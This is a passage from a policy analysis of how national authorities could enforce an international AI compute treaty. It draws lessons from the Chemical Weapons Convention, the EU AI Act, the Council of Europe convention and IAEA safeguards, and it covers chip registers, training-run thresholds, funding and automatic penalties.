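| Register chips and data centres | Location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, updated every 90 days | Demand records from owners and sellers, search buildings | Investigators, accountants, data-centre engineers |
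| Track shipments | 14 days' notice before chips move, and approval from the coalition | Stop and seize cargo | Customs officers who can recognise AI chips |
| Report training runs | Code, data and estimated FLOP for runs above 10²², before they start | Make developers disclose their plans and wait | Machine-learning engineers, secure computer systems |
| Host inspectors | Continuous checks at declared sites, and access to suspected sites within 24 hours | Enter private property, make staff cooperate | Technical escorts on call, with security clearance |
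| Punish violations | Penalties severe enough to deter | A criminal or regulatory offence | Prosecutors, researchers who can act as expert witnesses |
| Receive tips and accidental discoveries | Protected channels linked to the coalition's | Protect informants from dismissal and prosecution | Case officers, computer security staff |

Most of these tasks are similar to those of a British chemical weapons official. The main differences are the speed of the work and the expertise it requires.

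The time a training run takes follows from its size and the number of chips. With efficient use, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so

time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the ban threshold in 12 days, and one of 10,000 chips in just over a day. An AI authority that relied on yearly declarations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would learn about a forbidden run long after it had finished, and by then someone could have copied the model.

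Foreign inspectors would depend most on the national body for finding medium-sized clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Finding those requires sales records, interviews and building searches, and domestic authorities have much better access to all three than foreigners do. This helps only if the government wants to find the chips. A national body would be useless against its own government's secret project, just as a declaration law would have been against Syria's secret chemical weapons programme.

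Continuous monitoring would also take many more people than the OPCW's occasional visits. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident inspectors from the regulator, as a precedent for keeping officials at private sites constantly. At that ratio, a country with 50 monitored data centres would need 100 inspectors, plus staff to review training runs. International inspectors could fill some of these posts, but they would need escorts.

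Engineers who can read training code and recognise a forbidden method may be the hardest staff to hire, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. These engineers would also lack settled methods in some areas. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in a regulatory framework OpenAI proposed for the United States, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Methods for counting chips are more settled, and a new authority could start with that work.

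A national body can also have staff and powers but lack the independence to use them. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that China's technology regulators may lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It offers Chinese nuclear regulation as a better example, because two national bodies work alongside international inspectors, although both bodies sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party. On this view, competence and outside inspection can partly make up for a lack of independence.

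*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which names the Chemical Weapons Convention as one possible model for an AI treaty, points out that a domestic regulator has legal authority over companies at home but limited reach abroad. The coalition's inspectors could compare many countries, but they would still need the host government to give them access and to prosecute violations.

### How many countries have something to monitor

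Advanced AI compute is concentrated in a minority of countries. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that researchers at Oxford University had found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. The researchers looked at what the largest cloud companies offered customers, so they may have missed clusters that governments, universities and other companies keep for their own use.

The number of countries with something to register would depend heavily on the treaty's threshold. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing data centres with more than 1,000 chips, a rule most countries could probably ignore at first. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover a university with three standard eight-chip servers in one building. Under MIRI's limit, probably well over 32 countries would have chips to declare, and many of them would have only a few small clusters that are hard to find.

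Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, a research group that has tried to trace the world's chips from public sources. The figures show roughly how much a register would have to add to that public information.

| | Chips (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.1 | 6% |
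| Other owners, some small and some unknown | 3.4 | 17% |

Epoch AI identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search could do much better. Knowing which company owns a chip does not reveal which country the chip is in, and a national body can inspect only the chips on its own territory. A register would have to collect information that outsiders do not have, even for large companies with well-known owners.

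Few countries have laws that a compute treaty could build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined the rules for general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, South Korea and Singapore. Seventeen define what their rules cover, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Most of the others describe the technology or the content it produces. Their legislatures would need to adopt a new kind of rule before an agency could enforce a FLOP limit.

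### The EU's deadline for national authorities

The EU's AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024, provides the best available evidence on how quickly governments create AI oversight bodies. By 2 August 2025, each of the 27 member states had to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and supervises the organisations that test certain systems before sale. They also had to adopt rules on penalties by then.

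The Act is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention about how governments fund and staff their national authorities. Article 70 of the Act requires governments to give the authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and to report on those resources to the European Commission, the EU's executive, every two years. It also lists the expertise that staff must have, including an in-depth understanding of AI technologies and computing.

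Most governments seem to have missed the deadline. A week before it, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). Many had not announced their choice, and others had announced one but not put it into law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's public list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries.

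Eight is probably an undercount of the countries with an authority, since a government may have chosen one without appearing on the list. By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, reports that all member states complied with their duty to notify the Commission of their authorities. The two accounts probably measure different things, since the 2,000 are likely to include existing regulators of products such as toys and medical devices, which become responsible for the AI inside those products. CMS also notes that Germany's choice of its Federal Network Agency as the main authority was still in a draft law.

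In its directory, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separates authorities that a government has officially designated from those named only in a draft law or announcement, and marks the cases where nobody has identified an authority. This is more informative than the OPCW's method, which gives a total of 192 National Authorities without these distinctions.

The Commission can take a government that ignores EU law to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed the AI Omnibus, which would postpone the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The Commission gave delays in designating national authorities as one of its reasons. The proposal was still awaiting adoption in April 2026, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). Postponing the rules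 would spare companies from having to comply before anyone could supervise them, but it would also reduce the pressure on governments that were late, much as the OPCW's extension did in 2005.

EU members are mostly rich and have experienced regulators, and the Commission can sue them, so neither poverty nor a lack of possible penalties can explain why so many were late. The delay had few consequences for them at first because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. Governments also had to decide which of several existing regulators would get the new powers, and those regulators may have disagreed.

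The EU evidence is only a partial guide to an AI treaty, because national authorities mostly supervise uses of AI, while the Commission enforces the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. A member state could therefore comply fully with Article 70 without having anyone who can check a large training run or count the chips in a data centre.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can also join, and Canada, Israel and Japan have signed.

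Article 26 requires each party to establish or designate one or more "effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. These must be independent and impartial, and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. As written, this duty is stronger than the one in Article VII(4) of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a "mechanism" may be an existing data-protection office or human rights commission, and the article sets no separate deadline for having it in place.

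The convention had not taken effect by June 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and then a three-month waiting period, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The EU's entry from that June in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, gives a date of ratification but none for entry into force.

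Signatures have come more easily. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory in December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025). Armenia followed in January 2026 and Albania in June. A signature alone does not oblige a government to set up an oversight mechanism.

Even in force, the convention would do little to monitor advanced AI. Each party can either apply the convention's main obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to Overheid.nl. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and Article 26 does not require oversight bodies to visit data centres.

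### The commitments and calls of autumn 2026

Governments and companies made several promises about AI safety in late 2026, but none of the main ones requires a state to create a monitoring body.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six American companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These teams and auditors would do some of the work that the treaty drafts give to a national agency, but they would work for the companies and lack an agency's legal power to demand records or impose penalties.

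The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. Governments need somebody to send and receive such alerts, so the call may lead those that signed to name a contact office. But it sets no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

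On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His call does not bind governments, but if they negotiate a framework, they will have to decide whether oversight should come from an international body alone or also from an office in each country.

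## Design choices for an AI treaty, tested against the record

Researchers have already looked to the Chemical Weapons Convention for lessons about AI, but they have focused more on its inspectors than on its National Authorities. An early attempt, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), compared the OPCW with four other security arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals; the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls; and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

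They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical staff who can keep up with the field, and benefits that give countries a reason to join. They mentioned National Authorities in one sentence and used Syria as their main example of non-compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not discuss the many governments that had never passed the required laws.

Wasil was more sceptical in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (November 2024). Countries founded the IAEA after atomic bombs had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about the threat from AI. Enforcement also depends on the great powers. Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Wasil concluded that any AI agreement needs "national buy-in". The record of Article VII shows that a government can support a treaty, attend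 its meetings and still not pass the law needed to implement it.

The proposals differ on how to make countries comply. Wasil and colleagues stress shared benefits, such as access to useful AI applications. Trager and colleagues would restrict trade with countries that fail certification, and MIRI's draft allows force in the worst cases. The proposals also differ on how long an agreement must last. Wasil thinks it may only need to give researchers time to learn how to build superintelligence safely, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. At the Convention's pace, a ten-year agreement would end before half of its members had complete laws.

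### One hundred parties, thirty with data centres

How much the missing laws matter depends on which countries lack them. Suppose an AI treaty has 100 parties, 30 of which host data centres large enough to regulate. Suppose also that parties adopt complete laws at the same pace as under the Convention, where 28% had them after about six years, 46% after twelve and 67% after twenty-eight. The OPCW changed its test in 2013, so these figures are only a rough guide.

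The example also needs a distribution of compute. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories AI data centres and their owners' expansion plans, measured in electric power. It finds that the United States had 67% of the world's capacity in 2024 and projects 73% for 2030, when the three largest hosts would have 81% and the ten largest 93%. The example uses the 2030 figures and divides the remaining 7% equally among the other 20 hosts.

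The table shows how much of the world's compute would be in countries with complete laws. In the two middle columns, the parties with laws are chosen at random from the 99 other than the largest host, and the figures are averages. After six years, for instance, 27 of those 99 parties have laws and on average host 27/99 of the remaining 27% of compute, or about 7%. Adding the largest host's 73% gives 80%.

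| Years | Parties covered | Compute covered if hosts legislate first | If the largest host legislates, others at random | If the largest host does not, others at random | If hosts legislate last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 99% | 80% | 8% | 0% |
| 12 | 46% | 100% | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| 28 | 67% | 100% | 91% | 18% | 0% |

We can therefore infer very little about how much compute is covered by law from the share of parties that have laws. Of 100 parties, 67 could have complete laws after 28 years while every large data centre was in the other 33. This is unlikely, because countries with relevant industries have done more than others to carry out Security Council resolution 1540. It is more plausible that the country with the most compute would fail to pass laws, in which case laws in all 99 others would cover only 27% of compute.

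The shares are uncertain. The inventory, which relies on public evidence, puts China at only about 5% of capacity in 2030, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put it at around 15% of supercomputer performance in March 2025. If China's share is larger, a second government would be important, but the other 98 would still matter much less.

If a party with no law and no data centre acquired a one-gigawatt site in the sixth year, that site would have about 2% of world capacity, as much as six of the smaller hosts together. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announcements of sites at least this large in several countries that host little AI compute today, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil.

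The share of parties with laws would stay at 28%. Even if the other hosts had legislated first, the share of compute covered would fall only from 99% to 97%. But a gigawatt can power about a million H100 chips, and about 10,000 of them could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in just over a day.

The law would probably come long after the data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In the example, 72 parties have no complete law after six years, and 18 of them pass one in the next six. A typical country without a complete law would therefore have a one-in-four chance of having one by the time its data centre had been running for several years.

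### Law and a working agency before membership

The Convention allowed governments to join before passing the laws needed to carry it out, and some never passed them. An AI treaty could require a government to show that it has the necessary laws and a functioning agency before its membership takes effect.

Other agreements offer partial precedents. The Wassenaar Arrangement admits new members only if they have fully effective export controls, as Wasil and colleagues report. When the first START treaty took effect in 1994, the United States already had an agency to train its inspectors and escort Russian ones, created in 1988 for an earlier missile treaty. Australia, Canada and Britain passed their chemical weapons laws before the Convention took effect.

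However, a strict condition delays the rest of the treaty. If the Convention had required 65 countries with complete laws, instead of 65 ratifications, it would not have taken effect until about 2006. Governments would have had a reason to pass their laws sooner, but the ban, the inspections and the destruction of stockpiles would probably still have started years late.

A narrower condition would avoid most of this delay. A country could accept the ban and international inspectors on joining, but import large numbers of AI chips only after assessors had confirmed its law and agency. In the example, the 70 parties without data centres could join at once. The 30 hosts would face the stricter test, which resembles the certification that Trager and colleagues propose. Members would also have to refuse chips to countries outside the treaty. Otherwise, a company could avoid the test by building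 there.

### Lighter duties, and what happened when the IAEA tried them

Since 2013 the OPCW has used a shorter list of required measures for countries without declarable plants. The case for tiered requirements is stronger with AI. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of cloud computing that divides the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that mostly runs existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A country in the last group would not need engineers who can review training runs.

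The IAEA's experience shows how such an exemption can go wrong. Countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the reports and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that they do not divert nuclear material. In 1974 the IAEA published a standard small quantities protocol for countries that had little or no nuclear material and none in a facility such as a reactor. The protocol suspended most of the detailed safeguards procedures while a country met those conditions, according to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006).

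The IAEA could not easily check whether a country still qualified for the exemption, because the protocol suspended both the country's duty to file an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify anything there. A country could also build a reactor and keep the exemption until nuclear material arrived.

By 2005 the protocols were in force in 76 countries, as the IAEA announced when it changed them. Its Board of Governors had concluded that they were a weakness in the system. The Board considered two solutions, according to Arms Control Today, and chose to modify the protocols' standard text. On 20 September 2005 it made three changes:

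- A country with an existing or planned nuclear facility can no longer have a protocol, and a country that has one must tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a facility.
- Every country must file an initial report on its nuclear material and provide early design information on any facility it plans.
- The IAEA may carry out inspections.

The Board could not impose the new text on countries that already had the old one, so the IAEA had to exchange letters with each of them. On 30 June 2025, almost twenty years later, 86 countries had protocols based on the new text and 13 still had the old version. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) states that the agency can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for those 13. In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) was still urging the remaining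 countries to change or give up their protocols.

Saudi Arabia is the closest parallel to a country that acquires its first large data centre. It kept the old protocol while building a research reactor in Riyadh. Putting nuclear material into the reactor would have ended the exemption, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. Saudi Arabia gave up the protocol in the year to June 2025, after years of talks with the IAEA.

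An exemption under an AI treaty should therefore end when a government approves a large data centre or a company orders the chips. Waiting until the site is running would repeat the IAEA's mistake. Exempt countries would still need a ban with penalties, a duty to report chip imports and a legal right of entry for inspectors. The treaty should also let its members change the terms of all exemptions together, without a separate agreement with each country.

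Even with these safeguards, an exemption is riskier for compute than for nuclear material. The IAEA estimates how long each possible path to bomb material would take a country, and it gives the most attention to short paths. Its shortest category is two years or less. A company can build one of the largest AI data centres in that time and could presumably fill an existing building with chips much sooner.

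### A model law ready at signature

Governments signing the Convention in 1993 had no official model law to copy. Attaching a model law to an AI treaty from the start would take little effort and save some governments a year or two.

A model law would not solve the larger problem, because most governments without complete chemical weapons laws already have a draft. A single text also suits some legal systems badly, as the *Bond* case showed, so the model law should offer alternative clauses for federal countries.

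A model law might still help more with AI than it did with chemicals, because few legislatures have regulated a quantity of computation, while a chemical weapons law can build on existing rules about poisons and customs. Drafters could borrow some ideas from the older treaty. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* recommends that chemical weapons laws punish those who assist, encourage or induce a banned act. A similar clause in an AI law could apply to a cloud company that knowingly rents out chips for a banned training run.

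### Paying for national offices

Nobody publishes how many of the Convention's National Authorities have full-time staff. The Montreal Protocol's fund for ozone offices suggests that a small, steady grant can keep an official in the job. That fund's minimum grant is 60,000 dollars a year per office. At that rate, offices in the example's 70 countries without data centres would cost 4.2 million dollars a year.

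For many of these countries, an AI office would waste money, since its staff would have little to do except watch chip imports and attend meetings. It would be cheaper to fund one regional office for several small countries, or to add the work to an existing customs or telecommunications authority. Grants should depend on results, such as a finished law and a working import register.

Most countries that host large data centres are rich enough to pay for their own agencies, but an agency would need much more than 60,000 dollars. A single engineer who can review training code might cost more than that.

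Compute is easier to tax than most of what the Convention regulates. A yearly fee of one dollar on each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would raise about 20 million dollars, almost five times the cost of the 70 small offices. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so these five companies would pay most of the fee. It might be a steadier source of money than the yearly contributions whose late payment forced the OPCW to pause operations in December 2026. But the American government would have to agree to the fee, since all five companies are American.

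### Checking the agency from outside

Self-reporting gives the OPCW an incomplete picture of national laws, and it can also miss deliberate violations. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention send one another yearly reports, but the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees. Wasil and colleagues recount that Western governments learned its scale from defectors.

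Outside analysts have already found some evidence of possible AI chip smuggling without any special access. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared trade records and found that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with the smuggling of about 3 billion dollars' worth of chips, though the mismatches in chemical trade show that customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons. A treaty body could ask both governments to explain the gap.

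To find out whether a national agency works, assessors would have to visit, as the Financial Action Task Force's do, because trade data cannot show this. They could choose a data centre at random and give the agency a day to name the centre's owner, state how many chips it holds and cite the legal power to enter it. Visiting each of the 30 hosts every three years would take ten visits a year, compared with the 200 industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024.

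Governments will worry about secrets. The United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly because it worried about proprietary information and partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch a determined cheat. The concern about secrets applies much more to inspecting training runs than to assessing the agency, which does not require anyone to read a company's code. A treaty could therefore begin the assessments while members are still arguing about access to code.

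### Consequences that need no vote

Under Article VII, members had to agree on a penalty each time a deadline passed, and they never did. An automatic penalty would remove the need to agree, but it also has to affect something the government values. Many of the Convention's members evidently tolerated losing their vote. The IAEA's refusal to draw conclusions about countries with the old protocol has also been a mild penalty. In the year to June 2025, six countries changed or gave up old protocols, but 13 kept theirs.

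An AI treaty could require exporting countries to stop chip deliveries to any member that missed its deadline for passing a law and setting up a working agency, and to resume them once assessors had confirmed both. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than 500 million dollars over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. Companies planning a data centre would therefore have a strong reason to press the government to pass the law. Chemical companies rarely had such a reason, since the Convention's trade restrictions stop applying to a country once it joins.

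In the example, this rule would probably delay the unprepared country's data centre until the country passed the law. It would not affect the many countries that want no data centre, but a missing law matters least in those countries.

The rule would sometimes punish governments that were doing their best, because a war or the collapse of a coalition government can stop a bill that everyone supports. The treaty could offer these governments free legal help and a single extension of fixed length, with assessors rather than other governments deciding who qualifies. Without these limits, extensions could multiply as they did after 2005.

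Smugglers also get around chip controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. A ban on deliveries would therefore work best against companies that build large, visible sites and want to stay within the law.

### Limits that change faster than parliaments

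Five years after the Novichok changes to Schedule 1 took effect, only 43% of the Convention's members had confirmed that their national rules reflected them. An AI treaty could not tolerate that delay. Scher and colleagues put the fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability at about two-thirds a year. After n years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need

10²⁴ × (1/3)ⁿ

which after five years is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below even the level at which MIRI's draft would begin to monitor training. A country that was five years late in updating its limit would be enforcing one that no longer restricted the models it was meant to stop.

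The simplest remedy is for each national law to refer to the treaty's technical annex "as amended from time to time". The main objection is that some constitutions do not let a foreign committee widen a criminal offence.

A law could meet this concern by treating licences and penalties separately. New limits for reports and licences would take effect on the date set by the treaty, but prison sentences would apply only after the national agency had published the change. Until then, developers would still have to stop and ask for approval.

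National laws that update automatically when the treaty changes are of little use if the treaty's members cannot agree on the changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its control lists by consensus, and Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates, according to Wasil and colleagues. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness, because either the United States or China could veto a decision by the technical body. A safer rule would tighten the limits on a fixed schedule unless members voted to stop it.

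### When the largest host is reluctant

The choices above would influence small and middle-sized countries most. Since 2022, however, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. Neither country signed the Paris Call of November 2026, which asks for much less than a treaty would.

The United States was also slow to open its chemical industry to the OPCW, so the OPCW moved some inspections to other countries. Under an AI treaty, inspections elsewhere would not make up for failing to inspect the country with most of the chips. Stopping chip deliveries would not work well either, since American companies design most of the leading chips and China can make some of its own.

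Concentration also has an advantage, because two or three laws could cover most of the world's compute, and the governments concerned have the lawyers and engineers to write and enforce them. Wasil and colleagues suggest either an agreement between the United States and China, modelled on the START treaties, or a broader one that reserves seats or extra powers for leading AI nations. Reserved powers might persuade a reluctant government to join, but they would also help it block action against itself.

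Unlike Article VII, a treaty between rivals can also be enforced through retaliation in kind. If China did not register its chips, the United States could stop registering its own or resume restricted training, and China could do the same in return. The threat might make both governments pass their laws on time, but carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

The treaty could instead take effect only after both countries had passed their laws and assessors had tested their agencies. In the example, this would put about 78% of the world's compute under national law on the first day. Either government could also keep the treaty from taking effect by leaving its bill in committee.
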